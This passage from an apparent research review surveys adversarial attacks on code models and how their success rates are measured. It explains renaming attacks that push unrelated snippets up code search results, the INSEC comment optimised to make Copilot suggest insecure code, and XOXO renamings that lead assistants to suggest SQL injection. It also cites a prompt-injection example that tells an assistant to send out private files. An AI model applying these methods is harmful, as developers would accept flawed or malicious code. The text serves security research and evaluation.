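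An attacker needs only one place that works, so a defense has to hold against all five attacks. Before fine-tuning, the model detected about 2 of the 5,000 flawed functions both in unaltered code and under every attack. After fine-tuning, that number rose to about 48. But the share of flaws the model found in unaltered code fell from 31.04% to 24.72%, so it missed about 316 more flaws when nobody was attacking it.

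Defences against misleading comments have also faced adapted attacks. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that prompt instructions gave detectors little protection, but filtering out comments that can't be confirmed from the code, or analysing the code separately without its comments, helped much more.

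## Which attacks have been tried on the tools developers use?

Most of the results so far come from models that researchers trained or ran themselves. Developers usually use code models through a product, such as a search tool or an assistant in their editor, which controls the model's input. An attacker has to get altered text into that input, and researchers have tested three ways to do so.

| Tool | What the attacker controls | What the developer sees | Possible harm |
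|---|---|---|---|
| Code search | A snippet in the collection that the tool searches | A normal list of results with the wrong snippet near the top | Copying irrelevant or malicious code |
| Code completion | A plug-in that alters requests to the model | A normal-looking suggestion, but not the altered request | Accepting insecure code |
| An assistant that gathers context | A file in a shared project | A harmless edit, and later a plausible suggestion | Accepting code with a bug or a missing security check |

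### Code search

The attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* renames identifiers in an unrelated snippet to bring its vector closer to the vector of a chosen question, which moves the snippet up the search results. In one example, the attack takes a function that writes an astronomy file and changes its identifiers to names related to loading data, which brings it closer to a question about the fastest way to load data.

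The attack splits each name into tokens. It scores a replacement t′ for token t as

(e(t′) − e(t)) · g + 0.1 × max e(q) · e(t′).

Here e gives a token's vector, and g is the gradient of the similarity between snippet and question, summed over every occurrence of the token in that name. The maximum is over the tokens q in the question. The first part estimates how much the replacement would raise the similarity, and the second favours tokens that resemble the question's words.

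Suppose vectors have two numbers, with e(t) = (1, 0), g = (0.2, 0.5) and a single question token at (2, 0). A replacement at (1, 1) scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and one at (3, 0) scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The attack picks the second, although the first has the larger gradient term (0.5 against 0.4). It runs up to five rounds of changes and keeps the version most similar to the question.

The surrogate models were CodeT5+, with 110 million parameters, and OASIS, with 1.5 billion. The targets included Nomic-embed-code, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and Voyage-code-3, a commercial model available only through an API. Making 10,000 altered snippets with CodeT5+ took eight hours on one graphics card, or about three seconds each.

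Transfer also took far fewer requests than searching on the target. For 1,000 pairs of questions and snippets, an adapted version of CodeAttack sent Voyage-code-3 about 10.8 million requests and raised their similarity by 5 points out of 100. Snippets built on CodeT5+ raised it by 28 points and needed only 1,000 requests to check the result.

The main measure of harm is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across questions of 1/rank for the correct snippet. If the correct snippets for three questions rank first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58, or 58 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The following results are for CosQA, a set of 500 Python snippets and 500 questions, with CodeT5+ as the surrogate.

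| Search model | MRR before the attack | With 5 altered snippets per question | With 50 altered snippets per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 74.1 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| OASIS | 80.6 | 36.3 | 6.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.0 | 31.8 | 6.0 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 87.1 | 43.2 | 9.5 |

The 77-point drop that the paper highlights comes from the last column, where 50 of the 500 snippets had new names chosen for the question being tested. If all 50 outrank a correct snippet that used to come first, its reciprocal rank falls to 1/51, or about 2 on this scale. The scores near zero therefore partly reflect the number of renamed snippets per question.

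A second experiment was closer to a real service because all 20 questions shared one collection of 500 snippets, with one altered snippet aimed at each question. MRR fell by 38.2 points for CodeT5+, 14.4 for Nomic-embed-code and 11.9 for OASIS. For the last two models, the correct snippet stayed in the top five as often as before. When each altered snippet targeted four questions, so that the collection held only five altered snippets, MRR fell by 4 to 6 points. A real index may hold millions of snippets, many relevant to the same question, so an altered snippet would face more competition.

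The attacker doesn't need to guess a question's exact wording. When GPT-5.4-mini paraphrased the questions, the altered snippets gained almost as much similarity to the paraphrases as to the originals (25 points versus 27 for Voyage-code-3 on CosQA). The paper concludes that the attack targets the intent behind a question. But more than half of the tokens in the paraphrases also appeared in the originals, so shared words could explain much of the result.

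Language models can also search a repository without comparing vectors. In RepoQA, a test of this skill, the model reads a description and a set of candidate functions, then picks the one that matches. The attack replaced two unrelated candidates with altered versions built on CodeT5+. The table shows how often the models picked the right function before and after the attack.

| Language | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
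|---|---|---|
| Python | 96% / 81% | 95% / 79% |
| C++ | 92% / 70% | 92% / 72% |
| Java | 94% / 73% | 95% / 77% |
| Rust | 92% / 78% | 95% / 80% |
| TypeScript | 99% / 83% | 98% / 82% |

These are large drops for two altered functions. The new names had to keep the style of the old ones, such as their use of underscores. Without this rule, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy recovered to between 87% and 94%, but the vector-based models' accuracy barely changed. Language models may be better at ignoring strange-looking names. The accuracy figures measure how often the models missed the right function, but not how often they chose the attacker's.

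Retraining the search model did not solve the problem. CodeT5+ resisted the attack after training only on altered snippets, but its MRR on ordinary questions fell from 72.4 to 34.1. Training on a mixture of altered and ordinary data preserved its MRR and reduced the similarity gained by the old attacks from 39.9 points to 4.0, but new attacks built against the retrained model gained 34.7 points.

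All of these experiments promoted unrelated code rather than malicious code. The harm to a developer would depend on what the snippet does and whether they read it before using it. Someone who searches for a way to load data and finds a function that writes a file may move on to the next result. A snippet that does the job but contains a security flaw would be more dangerous.

### Code completion

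A completion tool sends the model the code before and after the cursor, and the model fills the gap. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) showed that one short comment in that request can make the model suggest insecure code. Their attack, INSEC, places the comment on the line above the gap. It uses the same comment in every request, so it doesn't need to search for one while the developer is typing.

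INSEC optimises a separate comment for each type of security weakness:

1. It starts with a varied pool of short comments. Some mention insecure functions, some suggest that a safety check has already taken place, and some are random.
2. It adds each comment to a few training tasks, asks the model for 16 completions per task, and uses simple rules to count the insecure ones.
3. It replaces random tokens in the comments and tests the new versions in the same way.
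4. It keeps the 20 best comments, old or new, and repeats from step 3.
5. It picks the final comment using tasks that played no part in the search.

With four training tasks, each comment produces 64 completions. If 16 are insecure with one comment and 48 with another, the comments score 25% and 75%, so INSEC ranks the second higher. The search needs only the text of the completions, so it works with label-only access, unlike most of the renaming attacks.

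Most of the final comments were only five tokens long. Much of the attack's success came from good starting points. For one weakness, a plain request for a shorter encryption key made CodeLlama-7B write insecure code every time, before any optimisation. For another, optimisation raised the share of insecure completions by GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct from 65% to 96%. The optimised comments often mixed recognisable words with symbols and fragments from several languages, and most made little sense to humans.

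Jenko and colleagues tested five open models from the StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeLlama families, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct through OpenAI's API, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The tasks covered 16 types of weakness in five programming languages. The researchers checked the completions with CodeQL, a static analyser. In a manual check of 50 completions, 98% of the flaws CodeQL reported were real.

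The share of insecure completions rose by about 50 percentage points across the tools. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct:

| Comment | Insecure completions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Optimised on StarCoder-3B | 55% |
| Optimised on CodeLlama-7B | 59% |
| Optimised on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself | 73% |

An attacker who can't query the target many times can therefore get most of the effect from a surrogate model. Optimising on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost at most $5.80 per weakness.

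An attack must leave the tool useful, or the developer will stop using it. Jenko and colleagues removed single lines from working programs and measured how often each model got the program working again, with and without the attack. Every model kept more than 78% of its original success rate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot lost almost nothing. In this test, the more capable models were better at ignoring the attack's comment when the task had nothing to do with security.

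The attacker has to decide in advance which weakness to encourage, but can get around this by inserting several comments at once. With all 16 comments inserted, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct still wrote insecure code almost twice as often as normal, but it also completed ordinary code less reliably.

Simple countermeasures either had little effect or made the tools worse at ordinary tasks. A comment asking for secure code lowered the rate of insecure completions only from 76% to 62%. Removing every comment from a request should stop this attack, but it lowered the models' performance on ordinary tasks by about 10%. A perplexity filter tuned to detect the attack caught more than 89% of altered requests, but it also rejected so many ordinary ones that the tool kept less than 30% of its performance. A filter set to accept all ordinary requests caught none of the altered ones.

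INSEC's weak point is how it gets the comment into the request. Jenko and colleagues built a Visual Studio Code plug-in that modifies the installed Copilot extension. The developer never sees the comment, and the plug-in works without further action after a restart. But a malicious plug-in can already run commands with the user's permissions, so it could steal passwords or change files directly. INSEC would therefore mainly appeal to an attacker who wants the victim to accept and publish flawed code.

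### Context gathered from a project

An attacker can also influence an assistant without touching the developer's computer. Assistants add code from elsewhere in the project to their requests, and other people may have written that code. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examined seven assistants, including Copilot and Cursor. All seven automatically gathered code from the current file, six also used other files, and two used other projects. None let the developer view, limit or log the code it gathered.

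The attacker in this case is a contributor who can commit changes to the project. They predict which feature a colleague will write next and which code the assistant will gather for it. They then use their own copy of the assistant to look for a new name that changes its suggestion. The renamed code still works, and the flaw appears only in the code the assistant later suggests to the colleague.

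Štorek and colleagues demonstrated this with Copilot and a small web application. After they shortened one variable's name, Copilot stopped suggesting a safe database search and suggested one that put the user's text directly into the database command. This flaw, called SQL injection, can let an outsider read or change the data. Copilot repeated the mistake across several sessions and when the variable was in a different file. The renaming looked harmless, so a reviewer would have had little reason to reject it.

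To find such names automatically, they developed Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS). A Cayley graph is a map of everything that a set of basic steps can produce. Here each step renames one identifier, and each point on the map is a sequence of renamings. GCGS measures the model's confidence in its own output as

(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the output and p(yₜ) is the probability of token t given the request and the tokens before it. The search has two stages:

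1. It tries a random selection of single renamings and records the confidence after each one. If the output becomes wrong, it stops.
2. If none succeeds alone, it combines them, starting with those that lowered the confidence most, and checks the output after each addition.

Suppose the confidence starts at −0.10, and three renamings, each applied alone, change it to −0.30, −0.25 and −0.12. GCGS starts with the first renaming, then adds the second and then the third. This works if renamings that each lower confidence lower it further when combined. Štorek and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that this is true on average, though it may not be true for every pair.

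Their main experiments imitated a real assistant by giving a model a programming task along with three solved tasks from the same dataset, in which they had changed names. They prompted the model to follow the style of that code and reuse it where possible, which may have given the altered names more influence. But the three tasks were chosen at random and often had nothing to do with the new one, whereas a real assistant tries to gather relevant code.

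The table shows five of the eight models tested, with the average number of queries in brackets. An attack on HumanEval+ or MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems, succeeded if it made a correct answer incorrect. An attack on CWEval succeeded if the new answer still worked but failed a security test. "Unguided" means the search tried only single random renamings.

| Model | Search | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | CWEval |
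|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Unguided | 92.0% (145) | 98.4% (75) | 40.0% (4,690) |
| GPT-4.1 | GCGS | 81.8% (150) | 40.7% (233) | 50.0% (4,144) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unguided | 93.7% (90) | 99.9% (22) | 48.9% (4,059) |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Unguided | 76.9% (283) | 95.3% (84) | 66.7% (3,143) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Unguided | 43.5% (501) | 73.2% (228) | 23.1% (5,927) |

Across all eight models, the attacks introduced bugs 83.67% of the time and vulnerabilities 52.26% of the time. Claude's API provided no probabilities, so GCGS could not guide the search on Claude, but random renaming still worked. On the open models, GCGS raised the success rate on the two sets of short problems by at most 8.8 percentage points. Most of the effect therefore comes from trying many names. Random names also did surprisingly well against the older classifiers.

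The security results come from very few tasks. The models' original scores on CWEval are all multiples of 4%, which fits a set of 25 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 48% securely before the attack, or 12 tasks, so its 50% attack success rate means the attack worked on about six. Claude's 40% rate means about four out of ten. These are real failures, but the percentages could change a lot with a different set of tasks.

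Many of the new answers would be hard to catch in review. For nearly half of the HumanEval+ tasks, at least one model wrote a faulty answer that still passed more than 90% of the tests. In the three security cases that Štorek and colleagues describe in detail, the models wrote working code with a missing or weakened check. In one case, the only change was the name of an unrelated function that greets a user, and GPT-4.1 wrote code that no longer rejected line breaks in text placed in a web header, which can let an attacker add headers.

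That function's new name had nothing to do with greetings, though, and a reviewer might well have questioned it. GCGS took its replacement names from a large collection of real code without checking whether they fit the code they were put into. The altered code scored well on CodeBLEU, but a strange name barely affects that score. The Copilot example looked natural, but it doesn't show that the automatic search would usually find names as good.

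Most of these tests used a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, where the output varies at random, the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on CWEval rose to 82.5%. Štorek and colleagues conclude that the attack is easier at this setting. But the model may also write insecure code by chance, which becomes more likely over a search of more than a thousand attempts. Repeating the original request the same number of times would show how much the renaming contributed.

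### How these attacks differ from prompt injection

In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads, such as a comment telling an assistant to send private files to a certain address. The attack works because the model follows text it should have treated as data. XOXO relies on how the model interprets ordinary code and contains no instruction, so *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes it as a semantic attack. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would not flag a renamed variable. INSEC falls between the two, since Jenko and colleagues say that its comment acts as an instruction, even though people often can't read it. Some studies combine both kinds of attack. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) report that vulnerable output rose from 3.5% to 37.4%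 over 2,800 experiments, but their attacks included direct instructions as well as misleading names and comments, so the total doesn't show how much of the increase came from the way the models read code.

### How close the tests came to real use

| | Code search | Completion (INSEC) | Context (XOXO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live product | None | GitHub Copilot, June 2024 version | GitHub Copilot, one example |
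| Closed models tested through an API | Voyage-code-3, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 |
| Vendor response | None reported | Researchers gave 45 days' notice and report no reply | Researchers say GitHub fixed the example |

The two Copilot tests are the strongest evidence that these attacks can work on a finished product, with its own prompts and safeguards. Jenko and colleagues tested their attack on many tasks but assumed that the attacker had already compromised the editor. The attack by Štorek and colleagues needed only a normal change to a project, but they demonstrated it on a single case, which they had prepared by experimenting beforehand.

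The API tests show that the models themselves are vulnerable, but they don't test the other parts of a product. For example, a search engine might also consider a project's popularity, and an assistant might scan its own suggestions for flaws. *HogVul*'s test on code from unfamiliar projects has the same limitation.

Štorek and colleagues tried the example again after reporting it and believe it no longer works, but they don't say what GitHub changed. Blocking one example is much easier than making a model give equally safe answers whatever names the code uses. When the researchers trained three small vulnerability detectors on altered code, GCGS still succeeded at least 87% of the time.

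The products have also changed since these tests. The Copilot version that Jenko and colleagues attacked is more than two years old, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 are several generations behind current models. Newer assistants often work as agents that read many files and run tests before proposing a change. Tests might catch some of the bugs that XOXO introduced, but they would not catch a missing security check unless somebody had written a test for it. The *NameTrap* results suggest that names can still mislead such agents.

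None of these papers reports that a real attacker has used one of these methods, but some cite real incidents in which attackers gained similar access. Jenko and colleagues point to malicious editor plug-ins with millions of installations, and Štorek and colleagues to the XZ Utils backdoor, which a trusted contributor hid in a widely used compression tool. These incidents show that attackers can get a malicious plug-in installed or a malicious change accepted.

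Such an attack would also be hard to recognise afterwards. Code models write insecure code even without an attacker, so to tell whether an attack caused a flaw in a finished program, an investigator would need a record of what the assistant had read. The assistants that Štorek and colleagues examined did not provide such a record.

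## Why are reported success rates hard to compare?

Suppose a researcher tests an attack on 1,000 programs. The model classifies 620 of them correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 310 of those. The usual definition of attack success rate divides 310 by 620, which gives 50%, but dividing by all 1,000 programs gives 31%. Suppose also that a fifth of the 310 altered programs don't compile or no longer behave like the originals. That leaves 248 valid adversarial examples, and the rates fall to 40% and 24.8%.

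| What counts as a success | Share of the 620 the model had right | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any changed answer | 50% | 31% |
| A changed answer on a valid program | 40% | 24.8% |

A paper could report any of these four figures as its success rate. The first column measures how often an attack overturns the model's correct answers. The second measures the drop in the model's overall accuracy, from 62% to 37.2% if only valid programs count.

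### One name, several measures

The paper that introduced CODA calls the usual measure the "rate of revealed faults". Other papers use the usual name for something else. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) attacks models that write comments, and it defines the success rate as

relative drop in output quality × valid rate,

where the valid rate is the number of altered programs that compile divided by the number of altered programs. If the average quality score falls from 20 to 12, the relative drop is 40%. If 90% of the programs compile, the "success rate" is 36%. But this doesn't tell us how many comments the attack spoiled, because a few may have become useless or all of them slightly worse.

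Multiplying the success rate by the valid rate can also mislead. Suppose an attack alters 100 programs, changes the model's answer on 50 and breaks 20. Multiplying the 50% success rate by the 80% valid rate gives 40%. But broken code may be especially likely to confuse a model, and if all 20 broken programs are among the 50 successes, the true figure is 30%. Counting the valid successes directly is safer.

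### How failed attacks disappear from the averages

Query counts have a similar problem. Suppose an attack on 100 programs succeeds on 40 after 50 queries each and fails on the other 60 after 1,000 queries each. It sends 62,000 queries in total.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean queries in successful attacks | queries spent on successes / successes | 50 |
| Mean queries per attacked program | all queries / attacked programs | 620 |
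| Total cost of each success | all queries / successes | 1,550 |

The first figure leaves out the failures and makes the attack appear to need 31 times fewer queries than the third does. The third is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs a certain number of successes. Duan and colleagues use the second formula, whereas Jha and Reddy describe their figures as the queries needed for a successful attack, so the two papers' counts are not comparable.

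The share of identifiers changed has the opposite problem. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* uses the pooled formula described earlier,

Σ nᵢ / Σ mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the number of identifiers in program i, nᵢ is the number that the attack renamed, and the sums run over the adversarial examples. But in one test of ALERT the reported share is 0.05%, or one identifier in 2,000. A successful renaming changes at least one name, and a short test function doesn't have 2,000 of them. The calculation therefore seems to include the many programs on which ALERT failed, as if it had left them unchanged. An attack that rarely succeeds would then appear to make very small changes.

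### Five attacks on the same models

That study, by Du, Wen and colleagues, is still one of the larger comparisons of attacks under the same conditions, with more than 150,000 attacks on individual programs and over 100 million queries. The targets were CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, all small by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

MHM and ALERT are the renaming attacks described earlier. ACCENT, another renaming attack, picks new names whose vectors are close to those of the old names. WIR-Random ranks identifiers by their influence on the model, then tries random replacements for them in that order. StyleTransfer, which Du and colleagues put together from earlier work, makes up to 500 structurally changed versions of a program. The success rates below are averages over the three models, and the figures for resource use are averages over all tasks.

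| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summaries | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6% | 37.3% | 90.6% | 1,614 | 4.4 |
| WIR-Random | 33.6% | 17.8% | 64.9% | 213 | 0.5 |
| ACCENT | 32.3% | 30.4% | 46.6% | 160 | 2.8 |
| ALERT | 10.1% | 8.8% | 42.2% | 1,946 | 4.3 |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 446 | 14.7 |

The ranking of attacks depends on the task, so an average over all three tasks would hide real differences. StyleTransfer almost never worked on clone detection, perhaps because those models had already seen pairs of programs that differ in similar ways. On vulnerability detection, it beat both ALERT and WIR-Random.

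Du and colleagues conclude that attacks with higher success rates usually need more queries. MHM fits that pattern, but ALERT used the most queries and had the second-lowest success rate. The number of queries is also a poor predictor of running time. StyleTransfer used about a quarter as many queries as MHM but took more than three times as long, because rewriting the programs is slow.

They also conclude that models are easier to attack on summarization than on classification. But some of the gap may come from the BLEU-4 criterion described earlier, which can count a harmless rewording of the summary as a successful attack.

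Their finding about naturalness has better support, because edit distance and code similarity don't seem to have the problem with failed attacks. However, some of the differences are very small. Programs that fooled CodeGPT had an average similarity of 0.9701 to the originals, compared with 0.9716 for CodeBERT. That difference is statistically significant but too small to tell us much about what a reader would notice.

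Comparing success rates by their relative difference can exaggerate a result. The paper reports that MHM outperformed ALERT by 184.60%, which is the relative difference between success rates of 57.83% and 20.32%. These rates are 37.5 percentage points apart.

### One attack, very different results

The results for ALERT also show how much a success rate depends on the model and the data.

| Test programs | Study | Detectors' accuracy on unaltered code | ALERT's success rate |
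|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet, C version | Duan and colleagues | 64% to 65% | 61% on average |
| OWASP Benchmark, Java | Du and colleagues | 97% to nearly 100% | 4% to 17% |
| Juliet, Java version | Du and colleagues | Described as similar to earlier results | Below 1% |

Low accuracy could explain much of the difference between the first two rows, as with the weak detectors that RNNS attacked. The languages and some of the models also differ, so accuracy may not be the only cause.

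Test suites often contain many variations on a few patterns. A detector that has learned those patterns may be very accurate and hard to mislead on that suite but do badly on ordinary software, so high accuracy doesn't prove that it understands the code.

### Does the altered program still behave the same?

A success counts only if the altered program is valid, and each way of checking this misses something.

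| Check | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The code follows the language's grammar | Undeclared variables, wrong types, changed behaviour |
| Compiling | Names and types are consistent | Changed behaviour |
| Reading by hand | A person sees no difference in behaviour | Subtle errors, and any program outside the sample |
| Running tests | The outputs match on the tested inputs | Differences on other inputs |
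| Formal proof | The change preserves behaviour in every case the proof covers | Errors in the proof's assumptions or in unverified software |

Combining checks helps. *NatGVD* compiled every altered file and compared 100 of them with the originals by hand. It found no errors, but if 3% of all the files were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time.

In the Juliet tests described earlier, Duan and colleagues put each altered function back into its complete source file. Counting only the programs that still behaved as before lowered the attack's success rate against CodeBERT from 98.82% to 97.57%.

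These rates cover only the 1,538 of 1,742 programs that could be run reliably. The attack was confirmed to succeed on about 1,501 of those. Its success rate across all 1,742 programs could be anywhere from 86%, if it failed on all of the other 204, to 98%, if it succeeded on all of them. The attack is therefore still very effective on this detector in the worst case, but the range is much wider than the drop of about one point suggests.

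A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee that a change preserves a program's behavior, but it takes far more work than other checks. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng et al., 2025) mentions that other researchers have formally verified control-flow flattening, a way of disguising a program's structure, in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. That proof doesn't cover a separate script that makes a similar change.

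In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found that 23 of 39 published code changes meant to preserve behaviour could alter what a program does. They identified 28 papers that use such changes and took the 39 from the code of four papers, including the authorship attack by Quiring and colleagues. They applied the changes to C and C++ functions from Devign and read up to 20 altered functions for each change.

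In one example, a function declares a variable `i` and uses it in two loops. The transformation moves the declaration into the first loop, which leaves `i` out of scope in the second. A compiler would normally catch this, but if the file also has a global `i`, the code compiles and the second loop uses the wrong variable.

Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation for any error they found, however rare, so their 59% figure doesn't mean that 59% of the programs in the original papers were faulty. They also used the transformations on new data, and some errors came from cases that the original code was not written to handle, such as functions containing assembly language. Their result does show that a transformation that worked in one study needs checking again in the next. The 16 transformations that passed may have faults too. If a transformation breaks 14% of functions, a sample of 20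 will miss the problem about 5% of the time.

### When the correct label is wrong

The success rate also depends on the dataset's labels, which determine whether an answer counts as correct. Large vulnerability datasets usually label the earlier version of a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) points out that a fix may also change functions that were never vulnerable.

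For example, a fix to the compression library zstd changes four functions, and the dataset BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that only one contained the flaw. The changes to the other three only added debugging messages.

An agent based on Claude Opus 5 examined all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. It rebuilt old versions of the software and tried to trigger each flaw.

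| Result | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| Flaw confirmed | 57.2% |
| Label rejected | 19.0% |
| Tested but undecided | 22.3% |
| Not successfully tested | 1.5% |

The two authors reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without seeing its answers. In each dataset, they agreed with at least 90% of its confirmations and at least 92% of its rejections. The agent's decisions matched an earlier manual audit of BigVul functions 77% of the time. Two manual audits matched each other at the same rate, so even specialists disagree about many of these labels.

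When a dataset has wrong labels, a corrected prediction can be counted as a successful attack. Suppose a detector flags 100 functions that the dataset labels vulnerable, but 20 of them are actually safe. An attack then makes the detector classify 30 of the 80 vulnerable functions and 15 of the 20 safe ones as safe. The reported success rate is 45%, which includes the 15 corrected predictions, but the attack hid only 37.5% of the vulnerable functions.

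Conflicting labels and duplicate functions also make success rates hard to compare. After removing comments and differences in spacing, Zhang and Chen found that 10.49% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in the three datasets also appeared with the opposite label. If copies of a function appear in both the training and test data, a model can classify it correctly from memory. A successful attack may then show only that the model no longer recognises the function. Repeated functions within the test data make the sample look larger than it is.

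When Zhang and Chen tested five existing detectors on corrected labels, every detector's F1 score fell, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul. Some of the drop may come from the smaller share of vulnerable functions in the corrected data, which tends to lower F1. Retraining on the corrected labels improved the scores of four of the five detectors on each dataset.

Newer datasets address some of these problems. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) introduces VulSpot, a set of 503,332 functions that keeps training and test data apart and rates how reliable each label is. According to the paper, some labels are still wrong, partly because functions that no fix has changed may contain undiscovered flaws.

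### Functions without their project

Many flaws can't be identified from one function. For example, copying data into a buffer may be safe only if the calling function has already checked the data's length. According to Zhang and Chen, an earlier audit found 39 real vulnerabilities among 100 functions from BigVul and 65 among 100 from DiverseVul, and judged that none could be recognised from the function alone.

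*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) explains that splitting software into functions makes labelling affordable but removes the calling code and build settings. The paper also cites evidence that detectors rely on accidental clues, such as particular variable names. When the code given to a detector omits the cause of a flaw, the detector has little else to rely on, so renaming a variable may remove most of its evidence.

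A success rate measured on single functions may not apply to a tool that reads the whole project. The calling code might let the model find the flaw even after the attacker renames the variables, but the attacker could also use other files to mislead the model. Only a test on complete projects can show which effect is larger. It would also show whether the altered function still works with the code that calls it.

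### Changing answers and missing settings

Large language models add another source of error because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time about a certain program, and an attacker tries 50 altered versions that have no effect on it. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

Because a model's output can vary between runs, an attack can appear to succeed even though its changes to the program did nothing. Researchers can check for this by also submitting the unaltered program 50 times. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation, but many products don't let users do that.

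A commercial service may also change after researchers test it, as Copilot seems to have done after the test described earlier. Someone who repeated the test and got a different result wouldn't know whether the original finding was wrong or the product had improved.

Missing settings can prevent a fair comparison even when anyone can download the model. Zhao, Das and Fard (2024), in *Studying Vulnerable Code Entities in R*, applied CodeAttack to code summarization in R, a language for statistics. They found little documentation for one of CodeAttack's thresholds, so they tried three values. The average quality score fell by 5.09 points with the lowest value and 4.25 with the highest. It fell by at least 8.56 points for Java, Python and PHP, but they didn't report the threshold for those languages, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from R.

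Missing software also limits which attacks researchers can compare. Hort and colleagues found 28 papers, nine of which did not share their code. Duan and colleagues compared Strike with four other attacks on clone detection but with only two on each of the other tasks, partly because the available software for some attacks didn't support those tasks.

### A minimum report

A reader needs only a few more figures to judge a success rate. The example column continues the 1,000-program case with invented results.

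| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version, test dates and settings | Version 2.1, 3 to 5 March, temperature 0 |
| Data and context | Single functions, duplicates removed, 100 labels checked by hand |
| Accuracy on unaltered programs | 620 of 1,000 |
| Changed answers within a fixed query budget | 310 of 620, with at most 300 queries each |
| Validity checks | 248 passed the tests, 62 failed, none untested |
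| Valid successes | 248 of 620, or 40% |
| Random changes with the same budget and checks | 93 of 620, or 15% |
| Unaltered programs submitted as often | 12 of 620, or 2% |
| Repeated runs | Five runs, 37% to 43% |

In this example, random changes already mislead the model on 15% of the programs, so the attack's search method adds 25 percentage points. As in a transfer test, the random changes should be of the same kind and size as the attack's.

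The experiment by Hort and colleagues shows why this baseline matters. They applied the 16 transformations that had passed their check to Devign functions without searching for harmful versions. Two detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, still changed their answers 49% of the time. These changes went in both directions, so the figure is not an attack success rate, but an attack that changed half of such a detector's answers would hardly be impressive. Answering at random would produce a similar figure. The detectors may be extremely fragile, or the altered code may have reached them in a different format from the original. Running the unaltered functions through the same software would help show which explanation is right.

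A fixed query budget matters because the limit can change which attack succeeds more often. Within 100 queries, one attack might succeed on 40% of programs and another on 20%, but within 1,000 queries, the first might reach 45% and the second 60%. The first is better for an attacker whom the service will soon block, and the second for one who can keep trying. Reporting success rates at several limits lets readers compare the attacks in both situations.

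Readers also need to know how many programs were tested. A success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way with 620 programs, ten points with 100, and about 30 with ten. Repeated runs measure a separate uncertainty, from random choices in the attack and the model's answers. Duan and colleagues ran each experiment three times and compared attacks program by program. This is more informative than comparing two averages because it accounts for some programs being easier to attack than others.
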